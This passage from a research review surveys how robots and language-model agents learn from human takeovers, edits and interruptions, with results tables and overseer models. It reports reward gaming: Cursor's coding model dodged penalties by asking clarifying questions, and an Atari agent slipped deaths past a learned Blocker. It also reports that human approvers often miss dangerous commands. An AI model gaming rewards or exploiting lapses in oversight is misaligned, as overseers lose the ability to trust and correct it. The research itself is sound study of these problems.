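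Handing back control is therefore also informative. The overseer does so when the latest plan looks acceptable, so the method does not count that plan among the rejected ones.

As in PPL, training combines the preferences with imitation, but here the imitation uses the original demonstrations. The researchers compared this method with copying the corrections, which they call HG-DAgger. They also collected some corrections without the headset, so the overseer could judge only from the robot's visible movements. The mixed data contained two runs with the preview and three without. The table gives success rates over 25 trials.

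| Training | Banana pick-up | Towel folding | Cooking a carrot | Lemon in a drawer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copying, with preview | 56% | 40% | 28% | 36% |
| Preferences, with preview | 56% | 68% | 52% | 40% |
| Copying, no preview | 56% | 48% | 24% | 20% |
| Preferences, no preview | 48% | 36% | 24% | 16% |
| Copying, mixed data | 60% | 52% | 36% | 60% |
| Preferences, mixed data | 16% | 20% | 0% | 12% |

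With the preview, preferences matched copying on one task and beat it on the others, by a wide margin on two. Without the preview, preferences did no better than copying on any task. Most of the differences without the preview were only one or two trials, but they give no reason to think that using a correction as a preference is always better than copying it.

The results with mixed data are harder to explain. On all four tasks, learning from preferences worked less well with mixed data than with either kind of data alone. The two kinds of correction may have given the robot conflicting signals. A person who takes over after a mistake often has to back the robot away first, so the preferred movement is a retreat, whereas a person who takes over early carries on with the task. Copying both kinds of correction is evidently less of a problem.

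Robots trained on corrections given with the preview also made far fewer needless recoveries, such as backing away when nothing had gone wrong, whether they learned by copying or from preferences.

### Comparing moments before and after a takeover

All of these methods compare the correction with what it replaced. Wang and Fitzgerald (2026), in *Learning from Human Corrections through Temporal Preferences*, also look for preferences in the robot's behaviour before the takeover. They used 876 corrections from an earlier study of how a robot's competence and the readability of its movements affect the way people correct it. In that study, 120 people had supervised a robot arm as it picked up and placed objects. From the corrections, they trained value functions in which

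P(the person prefers a to b) = Φ([V(a) − V(b)] / σ)

where V is the estimated value, σ is the amount of noise and Φ is the same S-shaped curve as in MILE.

Two hypotheses were tested about how the robot's behaviour looks to a person before they take over. In the first, it looks steadily worse until they step in. In the second, it seems to improve up to a peak and then decline. Nobody recorded when the peak occurred, so the algorithm alternates between guessing its time and updating the value function.

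For the time after a takeover, they compared the corrected path with the path the robot had planned. One version compared the average values of the two paths, and another compared them at 30 matching points.

The researchers judged the value functions by how well the functions identified where the robot was meant to put the object and predicted the time left until the takeover. The table shows results from the runs they used to choose their settings. The goal error is a KL divergence, so zero is perfect.

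| Source of the preferences | Goal error | Timing error |
|---|---|---|
| Before: steady decline | 0.16 | 0.94 s |
| Before: peak, then decline | 0.24 | 1.11 s |
| After: whole paths | 0.70 | 1.12 s |
| After: point by point | 0.07 | 1.18 s |

The corrections were most useful for inferring the goal, and the behaviour before them was most useful for predicting the takeover. The steady-decline hypothesis did better than the peak hypothesis on both tests, perhaps because the algorithm didn't have to estimate where a peak was. Comparing neighbouring moments also worked better than comparing all pairs of moments, so the timing of a takeover may be more informative about short-term changes than about the whole run.

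Unlike EIL, this approach needs only the order of the steps before a takeover, not a cut-off between good and bad steps. Shuffling the values in time made takeover predictions worse for five of the six models in the final comparison, so the order did carry information.

One of those models combined the steady-decline preferences with the point-by-point ones. Its advantage is that it did well on both tests, with the lowest goal error and nearly the lowest timing error, though it did not significantly outperform the better of its two parts on either test. It also beat a version of MILE that the researchers had adapted to learn value functions, and it did about as well with people whose corrections it had never seen.

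The training used the true goal of each task, which a deployed robot might not know. Every run in the data ended in a correction, so the models learned to predict when a person would step in but never had to predict whether one would. Wang and Fitzgerald have not yet used the learned values to control a robot.

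## When do people intervene, and how good are their corrections?

Algorithms that learn from takeovers all rely on some picture of the overseer, and most of them make at least one of these assumptions:

| Assumption about overseers | An algorithm that relies on it |
|---|---|
| They react at once | RLIF puts its penalty on the learner's last action before a takeover |
| They judge the learner's present action | RLIF's guarantee lets the decision depend only on the current state and action |
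| They apply a steady threshold | EIL has one fixed boundary between acceptable and unacceptable behaviour |
| They correct almost optimally | HG-DAgger copies whatever the overseer does |

Researchers often test these algorithms with simulated overseers that meet their assumptions by design, so only data from real people can show whether the assumptions hold.

### Stepping in when progress stalls

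Teegavarapu and colleagues studied eight people who knew how to operate robots remotely. Each person supervised a simulated robot arm as it learned three pick-and-place and assembly tasks with HIL-SERL. They watched through two camera views and could take over with a 3D mouse. The 24 training runs produced about 2,000 attempts and 200,000 steps, and a person was in control for about 40,000 of those steps.

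For comparison, the researchers trained a strong policy for each task, along with its value functions Q* and V*. The only reward was for success, so V* rises as the robot gets closer to finishing.

If people reacted to single bad actions, the robot's actions should have been worse at the moments when people stepped in. In fact, the value of the robot's action relative to the best available one was nearly the same whether or not anyone intervened. The difference lay in the robot's recent progress, which the researchers measured as

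progress = V*(sₜ) − V*(sₜ₋ₖ)

where k is a number of steps. For every participant, progress was lower before takeovers than at other times. A gripper that fumbles beside a can for ten steps may never make a serious mistake, but it also isn't getting anywhere, and people seem to respond to that.

The participants' task may have encouraged this pattern, since the study describes them as intervening when the robot was unsuccessful or making too little progress. A stalled gripper on a simulated table is also harmless, so participants could wait to see whether things improved, which a driver heading for a wall can't do.

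The findings are more complicated in *Enhancing Goal Inference via Correction Timing*, which uses a much larger dataset. A real robot arm made 7,435 attempts to put coloured shapes into matching holes, and the 120 people supervising it made 3,585 corrections. The robot followed planned paths, some of which led to the wrong hole or missed the holes. Participants believed that it was learning from them and that they would earn more if it succeeded.

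The researchers trained a neural network to predict when a person would grab the robot's arm. It used seven features of the robot's motion, such as whether the arm was heading straight for the right hole and how steadily it was moving. This network predicted corrections better than one that used only the efficiency of the path, particularly when the data included late corrections. The researchers conclude that people judge both the robot's current state and the motion leading up to it. But both networks had the earlier motion as input, so the comparison mainly shows that people respond to more than efficiency.

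Removing the distance to the correct hole from the features improved most of the predictions, which is surprising if people watch for progress. The tasks may explain the difference. This robot rarely got stuck and often moved smoothly towards the wrong place, so a person had to work out where it was going.

### A simulated overseer who loses patience

Teegavarapu and colleagues turned their finding into a simulated overseer that intervenes with probability

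α if V*(sₜ) − V*(sₜ₋ₖ) < δ, and β otherwise

They chose the window k and the threshold δ to fit the human data. The published settings are k = 9 steps, δ = −0.158, α = 0.60 and β = 0.38. Because δ is negative, the higher probability applies only when the value falls noticeably over nine steps. The fitted model therefore responds more to setbacks than to a robot that is standing still.

This model resembles the one by Zhu and colleagues, in which errors add up until the overseer steps in, but here good steps can cancel out bad ones because only the net change in value matters.

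The researchers compared its predictions with human data they had held back:

| Model of the overseer | Share of predicted interventions that were real | Share of real interventions it predicted |
|---|---|---|
| Intervenes at random, at the human rate | 8% | 8% |
| Reacts to a bad action | 11% | 45% |
| Reacts to a lack of progress | 18% | 61% |

The progress model did best, but more than four in five of the interventions it predicted were false alarms, so it is poor at predicting what a particular person will do at a particular moment.

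The progress model did much better at predicting which algorithms work with real people. The researchers ranked the six methods from their four-person trial of Q-OIL by final success rate, then repeated the comparison with each simulated overseer. The progress model gave the same ranking as the real people, a rank correlation of 1.0, and the other two did not. HG-DAgger did better with the overseer that reacted to bad actions than it did with people, and HIL-SERL did better with the one that intervened at random.

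Six methods can be ranked in 720 ways, so a perfect match is unlikely to be luck. But the human ranking comes from only four people and two tasks, and two of the six methods are versions of the researchers' own algorithm, Q-OIL. HIL-SERL and RLIF both failed with the human overseers, so the order of those two may not be meaningful. The model also needs V*, which is available only when someone has already trained a good policy for the task. The model can help researchers choose between algorithms in simulation, but a robot learning a new task couldn't use it to interpret a takeover.

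### What the moment of a takeover reveals about the goal

When a person corrects a robot, the timing is evidence about their goal, even before they have moved the arm very far. Suppose a robot carries a red block past the red hole towards the blue one. Someone who wants the block in the red hole has a reason to step in soon after the robot passes that hole, while someone who wants it in the blue hole does not.

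*Enhancing Goal Inference via Correction Timing* combines this evidence with the start of the person's push:

P(goal | time, push) ∝ P(time | goal, robot's path)^0.8 · P(push | goal)^0.2

The first factor comes from the network that predicts corrections. For each possible goal, it estimates how likely a person with that goal would have been to step in at that moment. For the second factor, another network uses the gripper's position and the initial velocity of the push to predict where the person will let go. The method then checks how well that point fits each goal. The exponents set how much each factor counts, and the researchers chose them by trying several values.

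For corrections in the first 70%, 80% or 90% of the robot's path, the combination identified the goal more accurately than either kind of evidence alone. When the researchers included corrections from the last part of the path, the combination did worse than the push alone. In that last part, the arm was usually close to the right hole, so its position was already a good clue.

Timing didn't help at all once the correction was over, because people tended to let go of the gripper very near the goal. It is useful mainly when the robot is meant to start helping before the person finishes the correction. Even that benefit is limited, since many participants waited until the robot had almost finished. Early corrections made up only 6.5% of the data, so the researchers didn't analyse them separately. Timing has another use in Wang and Fitzgerald's work, where preferences help to predict the takeover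 itself.

### Allowing for late reactions

A takeover can come late because the person waited, or because it takes time to notice a problem and move. Bi, Dhiman and colleagues (2020) model this reaction delay in *Learning from Interventions Using Hierarchical Policies for Safe Learning*. Their overseer takes over at time t if the situation at time t − k* looked dangerous enough, where k* is the unknown delay. In one driving simulator example, the car is already out of its lane three images before the overseer acts.

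Their first remedy, called backtracking, rewrites the steps before the takeover:

1. Keep a record of the learner's last M steps.
2. When the overseer takes over, assume that the learner's action M steps earlier was still right.
3. Replace the actions since then with a gradual transition from that action to the overseer's first one.
4. Add the rewritten steps to the training data along with the correction.

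Suppose M is four, the car was steering straight four steps ago, and the overseer's first action is to steer 20 degrees left. With an even transition, the steering angles for the three steps in between become 5, 10 and 15 degrees left. EIL would only mark such steps as bad, whereas backtracking also supplies a better action for each.

Backtracking uses a fixed guess, M, instead of searching for the moment of the error. The rewritten actions may also be too strong, since an overseer who reacts late has to steer more sharply than one who reacts promptly. If someone takes over because a gripper has been fumbling for several seconds, there may be no single moment of error, in which case a gradual transition to the person's first movement might make little sense.

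The second remedy splits the policy into two parts. One predicts a sub-goal, which represents the situation the car should be in shortly afterwards, and the other chooses the steering to get there. If the overseer is half a second late, the steering during that half-second is wrong, but the car is probably back in its lane a second later, so the sub-goal is still good. In the simulator, predicting sub-goals 1.25 seconds ahead worked best. With a much shorter interval, the car behaved like an ordinary reactive learner, and with a longer one, it struggled to follow its own sub-goals.

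The car drove furthest between interventions when Bi and colleagues used both remedies. However, their expert combined a person and an automatic controller, so the experiment provides little evidence about how long people take to react or how much that delay varies.

Zhu and colleagues measured the effect of delay more directly. They trained HG-DAgger on three equal-sized sets of corrections for a simulated humanoid, using an automatic overseer whose delay they could control. The average reward was 4,165 with short delays, 3,714 with medium ones and 3,343 with long ones.

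In Learning from Delayed Intervention (LfDI), the overseer rates each takeover on a four-point scale. A 1 means the learner had made a minor mistake, a 2 usually means it would have crashed within ten steps, a 3 means it needed help immediately, and a 4 means help came too late. The overseer can give these ratings after the session.

The ratings allow comparisons between stretches of driving. If one stretch led to a takeover rated 3, its total error must have exceeded the limit for level 3. If another stretch passed without a takeover while the overseer was applying the limit for level 2, its total error must have been lower than the first stretch's. LfDI trains a cost function on many such pairs, and the function gradually learns which actions led to takeovers. LfDI then trains the policy to avoid high-cost actions and to copy the corrections.

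The table shows results with human overseers on a simulated motorway. A run failed if the car crashed or left the road.

| Method | Distance travelled | Failed runs |
|---|---|---|
| LfDI | 928 | 34% |
| LfDI with less accurate ratings | 706 | 58% |
| HG-DAgger | 510 | 85% |
| EIL | 130 | 100% |

EIL's car drove the fastest and failed every time, probably because late takeovers left many bad steps among the ones EIL counted as good. LfDI also had extra runs without an overseer, but when these were left out it failed in 50% of runs, still less often than HG-DAgger. Its advantage was smaller on other roads. At a roundabout, LfDI completed 72% of runs and HG-DAgger 61%. At a junction, both completed about the same number of runs, though LfDI crashed slightly less often.

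### When the correction is worse than the mistake

Teegavarapu and colleagues also used their value functions to compare each human action with what the robot would have done in the same state. The human's action was better in 52% to 70% of corrections, compared with 50% expected by chance.

They then estimated how much longer the task would take after a given action than after the best one:

suboptimality = steps to finish after this action / steps to finish after the best action

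The average ratio was 3.16 for corrections and 1.91 for people's full demonstrations. These ratios exaggerate small delays near the end of a task, because needing six steps instead of two counts the same as sixty instead of twenty. But corrections were also poor when judged as a whole. In 83% of them, the robot approached the goal more slowly than the strong policy would have, and in 30% it ended up further from success than when the person took over.

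All these figures depend on value functions learned from data, which could be wrong about unusual situations. The measure also rewards speed, so it penalises caution. Even so, corrections scored worse than demonstrations by the same measure, probably partly because a person who takes over has to start from wherever the robot got into difficulty.

The people and the robots also tended to settle on different ways of doing the task. After training, the robots often preferred different actions from the ones people had shown them in the same states, and the robots' choices were at least as good according to the value functions. For example, a person might grasp an object from the left while the robot was learning to grasp it from the right. Either grasp can work, but a robot that copies one while practising the other may learn an awkward mixture. The overseer can't easily avoid this, because the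 robot's earlier behaviour may not show which strategy it is developing.

Corrections can be even harder to give when the robot's body is complicated. In *ROVE* (2026), operators wearing motion-capture equipment corrected a humanoid robot with human-like hands. To take over, they first had to match the robot's pose, and even skilled operators then hesitated, pulled the hands back or needed time to adjust. The robot trained with HG-DAgger often hesitated too, and it did worse than one trained only on demonstrations on both test tasks, wiping a whiteboard and putting bread in a toaster.

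*ROVE* deals with this by dividing each correction into an adjustment period and a recovery. It puts a large penalty at the end of the adjustment period instead of at the takeover, so its value function gives low scores to the operator's fumbling as well as to the robot's mistake. Training then favours the actions that lead to progress. Over three rounds, the success rate rose from 45% to 80% on the whiteboard task and from 57% to 87% on the toaster task. This is more cautious than Recap, which labels every human correction as good.

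### Expectations and attention

How readily people step in can also depend on how well the robot has done so far. In *Effects of Robot Competency and Motion Legibility on Human Correction Feedback*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) had 60 people supervise the same shape-sorting task for 64 trials each. The robot was on course to succeed in 75% of trials for half of the people and in only 25% for the other half. People corrected the more competent robot sooner, although the researchers had expected them to trust it too much and correct it too late.

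| Per person, over 64 trials | Incompetent robot | Competent robot |
|---|---|---|
| Trials heading for failure | 48 | 16 |
| Share of these that people left uncorrected | 11.3% | 2.8% |
| Share of good trials that people corrected needlessly | 2.0% | 9.8% |
| Failures among uncorrected trials | About 5 in 21 | Fewer than 1 in 44 |
| Needless corrections among all corrections | Fewer than 1 in 43 | About 5 in 20 |

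The last two rows follow from the averages above them. People also stepped in sooner with the competent robot, typically when it had about 15% of its path left, compared with 4% or 5% for the incompetent one. This difference didn't appear when the robot's movements disguised where it was going.

Wang and colleagues suggest that people hold a competent robot to a higher standard and give an incompetent one the benefit of the doubt. Whatever the reason, people can take over from one robot but not from another that makes the same movement. A takeover was weaker evidence of a mistake when the robot was competent, and a lack of intervention was weaker evidence of success when it was incompetent. The paper nonetheless advises that algorithms trust a lack of intervention less when the robot is competent, which is hard to reconcile with these error rates.

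Zhu and colleagues made the opposite assumption about trust and asked their overseers to tolerate larger errors as the learner improved. Both could be true, depending on how reliable the robot is. Even the competent robot in the shape-sorting experiment was heading for failure in a quarter of its trials, so people had good reason to keep watching.

Research on automation mostly concerns systems that fail much less often. *Towards a Theory on Process Automation Effects* (2025) describes automation complacency, in which people expect a system to work without knowing whether it will, and the related problem of automation bias, in which they rely on it without checking. According to *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), the psychologists Parasuraman and Manzey found that these problems affect experts as well as novices and that training does little to prevent them, so telling overseers to pay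 attention is unlikely to be enough. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) adds that people who use AI continually can lose the skills they need to step in, which would make their corrections worse as well as rarer.

A recent experiment with an AI coding agent shows how quickly attention can fade. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 people six short programming tasks each. In two tasks the agent's code was correct, in two it had a fault that made the automatic checks fail, and in two it had a fault that the checks missed. The researchers had warned everyone that the checks covered only basic functions.

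People fixed the hidden fault in 28 of 71 cases. They still rated their confidence in the code at 4 or 5 out of 5 in 79% of the cases where they missed it.

Seeing the agent fail made people more careful, but apparently not for long. They fixed 12 of 24 hidden faults when the previous task had contained a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. The second figure comes from six people. Some faults were also much harder to find than others, but the difference remained after the researchers adjusted for difficulty.

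If robot overseers behave similarly, the absence of an intervention is stronger evidence that the robot is acting well just after a takeover than after a long trouble-free stretch. Suppose 10% of outputs are faulty and people never reject a good one. At the detection rates in this experiment, about 5% of the outputs they accept just after a failure would be faulty, compared with 9% later on. Later acceptance is hardly any evidence, since 9% is close to the 10% fault rate among all outputs. An algorithm like EIL, which gives every step without an intervention the same label, would learn most of its "good" behaviour from the periods when people were paying least attention.

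Silence can also be a sign of close attention. In the coding experiment, people who fixed a hidden fault spent 62% of the task without typing, compared with 43% for people who missed it. They also took longer, 10.8 minutes compared with 5.8. Dissanayake and colleagues found that eye movements and heart rate did not distinguish the two groups as reliably. The time someone spends before accepting a result may therefore be a better guide to how reliable their approval is than how confident they say they are.

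## What do edits and interruptions tell a language model?

People also supervise language models, mostly by editing what a model writes or interrupting what it does. Like a takeover, an edit provides both a demonstration (the new text) and an evaluation (the decision to change the old text). The size of the edit also gives a rough idea of how bad the draft was.

### One edit, three readings

Suppose a user asks a writing assistant for an email requesting a report. The assistant drafts "Please send the report soon", and the user changes "soon" to "by Friday". Let x be the request, y the draft and y′ the edited version. *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits* (Misra, Pacchiano and colleagues, 2026) describes three ways to train a model on an edit like this.

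- As a supervised target, y′ is the text to copy. Training maximises log π(y′ | x), as in behavioural cloning.
- As a preference pair, the edit means only that y′ is better than y. Training uses DPO, a contrastive preference loss that compares the new model with π_ref, the model that wrote the draft.
- As a cost, the edit measures how far off y was. Changing "soon" to "by" and inserting "Friday" makes two changes to a five-word draft, a cost of 0.4. Training looks for drafts with a low expected cost that π_ref might plausibly have written.

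The DPO loss is

−log σ(β · [log(π(y′ | x) / π_ref(y′ | x)) − log(π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x))])

Suppose the model originally wrote the draft 20% of the time and the edited version 1% of the time, and that training changes these to 10% and 4%. With β = 1, all three measures improve:

| Reading | Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised target | −log π(y′ given x) | 4.6 | 3.2 |
| Preference pair | DPO loss | 0.69 | 0.12 |
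| Cost | The draft's share of the expected cost | 0.08 | 0.04 |

The three measures diverge if the model instead replaces half of its "soon" drafts with "Could you send the report this week?" and writes the user's edited version no more often than before. The supervised loss stays at 4.6 because it depends only on how likely the model is to write the edited version. The preference loss falls to 0.41 because the rejected draft has become less likely. The expected cost falls only if the user would edit the new sentence less than the old one.

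All three readings can also teach the model something false. If the request didn't mention Friday, the user added a fact the model couldn't have known, and training on the edit may encourage the model to invent deadlines.

### Which reading works best?

Misra and colleagues prove that the answer depends partly on how thoroughly people edit. They assume that users tend to turn worse drafts into better ones, and that any draft has at least a probability γ of becoming the best possible response in a single edit. Then

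distance from ideal after an edit ≤ (1 − γ) · distance before it

where the distance compares the probabilities of all possible responses. If the model starts at a distance of 0.5, one round of edits brings the text within 0.05 of ideal when γ is 0.9, but only within 0.4 when γ is 0.2. A model that copies the edits perfectly inherits whatever distance remains, and more data of the same kind won't remove it.

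Learning from preferences has no such limit, because an edit can improve a response without making it ideal. But it needs data varied enough to tell good policies from bad ones. Learning from costs needs the least data when the cost is simple to predict and the original model already writes good responses fairly often.

To test this, Misra and colleagues had one language model write summaries and emails while another played a user with hidden preferences, such as "brief" or "bullet points". A thorough editor enforced every preference, and a partial editor enforced a random few. The table shows the average size of a thorough editor's subsequent edits to each trained model's drafts, as a fraction of draft length.

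| Training method | Summaries, thorough editor | Summaries, partial editor | Emails, thorough editor | Emails, partial editor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.51 | 0.49 |
| Supervised | 0.54 | 0.93 | 0.42 | 0.45 |
| Preferences | 1.08 | 0.83 | 0.34 | 0.34 |
| Both losses together | 0.21 | 0.36 | 0.34 | 0.49 |
| Choosing among the three trained models | 0.28 | 0.44 | 0.42 | 0.37 |

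As the theory predicts, supervised training on summaries was nearly useless with the partial editor, and training on preferences worked better. But with the thorough editor, training on preferences made summaries worse than no training. The models trained on preferences tended to repeat themselves until they reached the length limit, which may partly explain this, although the researchers cut off the repetitions.

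The last method tries out the three trained models during use and gradually favours the one whose drafts need the least editing. It never came first, but it was always within 0.09 of the best. It is the only method in the table that uses the size of an edit. The researchers analysed training directly on edit size but didn't run it, because it was hard to implement.

### Writing down what the user wants

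An edit can also improve later drafts without changing the model. *Aligning LLM Agents by Learning Latent Preference from User Edits* (Gao, Taymanov and colleagues, 2024) introduces a method called CIPHER. It prompts a language model to describe the preference behind each edit, for example "concise, with bullet points". For a new request, CIPHER finds the most similar earlier requests, combines their preference descriptions and adds the result to the prompt. The user can read and correct the descriptions.

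GPT-4 wrote the drafts and simulated the user, whose preferences depended on the type of document. Over 200 rounds, CIPHER reduced total editing by 31% for summaries and 73% for emails. A version given the true preferences reduced it by 86% and 94%, so CIPHER fell well short, especially on summaries. In a small test with people, a majority preferred CIPHER's summary to the best competing method's in 11 of 15 pairs.

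If the user barely changes a draft, CIPHER records that the description it used was correct. This worked in the experiment because the simulated user checked every draft. If a real user sent an email without reading it, CIPHER would record the description as correct even if it was wrong.

### Turning users' reactions into rewards

In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues describe how Cursor trains its coding model on the reactions of real users. The reward depends on signals such as whether the model's edits stay in the user's code and whether the user sends a dissatisfied reply. Cursor can release an updated model every five hours, so nearly all the training data come from the model it is improving. In a live comparison, the model's edits stayed in the code 2.3% more often and dissatisfied replies fell by 3.1%.

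The model also learned to avoid bad reactions without doing better work. At one point it put off risky edits by asking clarifying questions, because the reward didn't penalise code it hadn't written. The rate of editing would have collapsed if the company hadn't noticed and changed the reward. The lunar lander similarly avoided emergency stops by staying in the air.

### When a stronger model is the teacher

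A coding agent may take dozens of turns to fix a bug, reading files, running tests and changing code. Covariate shift is a problem for these agents too, so researchers have begun to train them with DAgger, using a stronger model in place of the human expert.

In *Revisiting DAgger in the Era of LLM-Agents*, Li, Qiang and colleagues (2026) trained small agents with 4 and 8 billion parameters. Each agent, as the student, shared the turns with a teacher, whose share shrank as training went on. The table shows the proportion of real software problems the students solved on the SWE-bench Verified benchmark.

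| Training | 4 billion parameters | 8 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11.2% | 7.7% |
| Copying the teacher's successful runs | 22.9% | 23.4% |
| On-policy distillation | 23.4% | 26.2% |
| DAgger | 27.3% | 29.8% |

In on-policy distillation, the student takes every turn itself. Weak students often got stuck early, so much of the teacher's advice concerned runs that were already failing. Letting the teacher act some of the time produced more useful runs. Copying and DAgger also differed in how closely the smaller student's choices matched the teacher's in situations the student had created. With copying, the measured difference fell at first and then grew again as training continued, whereas with DAgger it stayed low, as covariate shift would predict.

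*Imitation Learning for Multi-turn LM Agents via On-policy Expert Corrections* (Lauffer, Deng and colleagues, 2025) uses a method closer to a takeover. The student begins the task, and at a random point in the first 30 turns an expert model takes over and finishes it. Training uses only the expert's turns from runs whose final code passes the tests. Agents trained this way solved 13–14% more problems than agents trained on complete expert runs. Training on the student's own turns as well could make the agent much worse, even when the runs had succeeded.

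As in AggreVaTe, the takeover happens at a random time, so its timing doesn't reflect a judgement of the student. A teacher model can label every turn, which would tire a user, but unlike the user, it has no better access than the student to preferences the user hasn't expressed.

### Why people interrupt coding agents

People who use coding agents often judge the agents' work themselves. Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues (2026) collected almost 18,000 sessions from open-source programmers for *SWE-chat*. Users interrupted the agent in 4.5% of turns and objected to its work or reported a failure in 45.7%.

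Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined how people's supervision of its agent Claude Code changes with experience. New users let it act without asking permission in about 20% of sessions, and very experienced users in more than 40%. Interruptions also rose with experience, from 5% of turns to about 9%. Experienced users seem to have switched from checking each action in advance to stepping in when they see a problem. An action going ahead therefore doesn't mean they approved it.

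Claude also classified the reasons for 500,000 interruptions. The most common were:

| Reason | Share of interruptions |
|---|---|
| To supply missing technical context or a correction | 32% |
| The agent was slow, stuck or doing too much | 17% |
| The user had enough help to continue alone | 7% |
| The user wanted to take the next step personally | 7% |
| The user had changed the requirements | 5% |

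The last three reasons account for 19% of interruptions, and none of them implies that the agent did anything wrong. RLIF would still score the agent's last action as −1 in every case.

People may also not know what they want until they watch the agent. In Guo, Arangarajan and colleagues' *Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents* (2026), 20 people each completed 20 tasks with a web-browsing agent. Some didn't think to specify a brand of toothpaste until they saw the agent choosing one. Their interventions are good evidence of what they want now, but the agent had followed its instructions.

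Participants also differed in how they shared control. Some intervened briefly and let the agent continue, while others stepped in late and finished the task themselves. A user who never hands back control gives no sign of what agent behaviour they would have accepted after stepping in.

### Code that users delete or never read

Much of people's disapproval never appears in the chat. Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, found 16,118 breakdowns in 20,574 sessions by looking for users' objections. They point out that this method misses users who discard the agent's code or fix it themselves without objecting.

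Baumann and colleagues could see some of this because their data link each session to the code the user eventually saved. About 59% of the agents' code survived. Users deleted around 30%, and the published breakdown implies that they rewrote only about 3% by hand. A deletion, like an emergency stop, rejects the agent's work without showing a better version.

Code that users keep isn't necessarily good. In sessions where the agent wrote nearly all the code, users kept 65% of what it wrote, compared with 56% when they and the agent both wrote code. But the code saved from sessions where the agent wrote nearly everything introduced about three times as many security flaws per line. Users may have checked it less carefully.

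Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gives more direct evidence that people approve things without reading them. Users accepted 97% of requests for individual actions but rejected 39% of the plans Claude Code submitted for approval. In an experiment, 1,053 paid testers each received one clearly dangerous command among their ordinary requests, and only 13.6% blocked it. The rate was about 17% early in a session and 5% after 50 or more requests.

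At such a low detection rate, approval is hardly any evidence that a command is safe, as with the hidden faults that programmers missed in the coding experiment. The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less reason to be careful. Anthropic also published the results to support replacing most of these requests with an automatic check. Even so, the contrast with plans suggests that approval is stronger evidence when the decision is substantial and people aren't asked to make it every few seconds.

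### Feedback that arrives too late

A driver corrects a car in the state where the trouble occurs, but a user usually edits a language model's output after the model has finished. In a coding session, a complaint may concern something the agent did several turns earlier. The algorithm then has to identify which action caused the complaint, and a new version of the agent may never take that action.

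Old sessions are hard to reuse with a new agent because the user's messages respond to what the original agent did. If a user told an agent not to save its changes yet, the message makes no sense to an agent that hasn't saved anything. In *SWE-WhatIf*, Kim, Wu and Kim (2026) therefore use a language model to infer what the user wanted and when they would object, and then to play that user with a new agent. They tested this simulated user on 89 sessions by comparing an agent that repeated the actions the real user had objected to with one that avoided them. The second agent did better in 66% of comparisons, counting ties as half. With three other simulators, the figure was between 51% and 56%. The simulated user was still unreliable, and in about half of the runs it asked for work that the real user had never requested.

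Late feedback matters most when the agent's actions are hard to undo. Someone can fix a bad draft before sending it, but if an agent has already sent the email, a correction only helps with the next one. Such actions are fairly rare so far. Anthropic estimated that 0.8% of the actions agents took through its programming interface were irreversible. Tang and colleagues found that 90.5% of breakdowns made extra work for users and reduced their trust but did no irreversible damage to their systems.

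Some participants in the study by Guo and colleagues took over to prevent the agent from making a mistake they couldn't reverse. These takeovers may follow perfectly good actions, like the forecast-based takeovers that seem to have misled EIL.

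## How safe is learning under a human who can take over?

An overseer who stops an agent before it does something irreversible prevents harm during learning, but the agent may still be unsafe once nobody is watching. Kelly and colleagues make this distinction in HG-DAgger, where the overseer is responsible for safety during training and the finished policy acts alone during testing.

### When an overseer can prevent harm

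An overseer can prevent an accident only if they are paying attention, can see the danger coming, have time to react and can regain control. Kelly and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that HG-DAgger isn't suitable where the expert "cannot quickly identify and react to unsafe situations".

Suppose a car travels at 20 metres per second, or about 45 miles per hour, and needs 40 metres to brake to a stop. An overseer who takes a second to react adds 20 metres. If something appears 50 metres ahead, the overseer can't prevent the collision, although the car could have stopped by itself. Kelly and colleagues note that a car can be on a clear stretch of road and already be certain to crash.

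The real-car tests also didn't rely on the teacher's takeovers for safety. The teacher used a second steering wheel and set of pedals, while a separate safety driver monitored the car throughout.

Attention is probably the hardest condition to guarantee, since people become less vigilant when nothing seems to go wrong.

### Blocking catastrophes in Atari games

In *Trial without Error*, Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017) ask whether an agent can do reinforcement learning without causing a single catastrophe. They define a catastrophic action as one the overseer would find unacceptable even at the start of training. For example, a car may drive too slowly while it learns, but it must never hit a pedestrian. Ordinary trial and error can't meet this standard, because the agent learns that an action is bad only by trying it or a similar one.

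Their method works as follows:

1. The agent proposes an action, and a human who watches every frame of the game either allows or blocks it.
2. If the human blocks the action, they substitute a safe one, and the agent receives a penalty in place of the usual reward.
3. After 4.5 hours, a neural network called the Blocker learns to imitate the human's decisions.
4. The Blocker replaces the human for the remaining 12 to 24 hours of training and never stops overseeing the agent.

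Losing a life in an Atari game does no real harm, so the researchers chose certain outcomes to treat as catastrophes. Two of the researchers acted as overseers and slowed the games down to keep up. They also set the Blocker to block some harmless actions rather than risk allowing catastrophic ones.

| Game | Catastrophe | Result with oversight |
|---|---|---|
| Pong | The paddle goes near the bottom of the screen | None |
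| Space Invaders | The agent shoots its own defensive barriers | None |
| Road Runner | The agent loses a life on the first level | 0.0001 per frame, compared with 0.005 without oversight |

Without oversight, the agents caused more than 10,000 catastrophes in each game.

The researchers also trained agents that received large penalties for catastrophes but were not blocked. These agents never completely stopped causing catastrophes, in Pong seemingly because a network that keeps learning can forget what it learned earlier. Even the protected agent, after mastering the game, still attempted a catastrophe about once in 80 episodes, so its perfect record depended on the Blocker. The attempts stopped only when the researchers turned off both learning and random choice.

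Road Runner was harder because an agent can score more by dying at the right moment. It then repeats part of the first level, where points are easier to get than on the second. The first version of the Blocker prevented the usual way of exploiting this. But after 16 million frames, the agent learned to wait in the top right corner for its pursuer, the Coyote, to kill it. The Blocker didn't detect the danger, and deaths rose almost to the level without oversight. The researchers then spent 20 minutes correcting labels in the Blocker's training data, which cut the death rate by a factor of 20 but not to zero.

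### How long would a human have to watch?

Saunders and colleagues estimate the human time as

C = t × ρ × N

where t is the time a person needs to judge one observation, N is the number of catastrophic examples the Blocker needs, and ρ is the number of observations for each such example. In Pong, t was 0.8 seconds, ρ was 166 and N was 120, which gives just over four hours.

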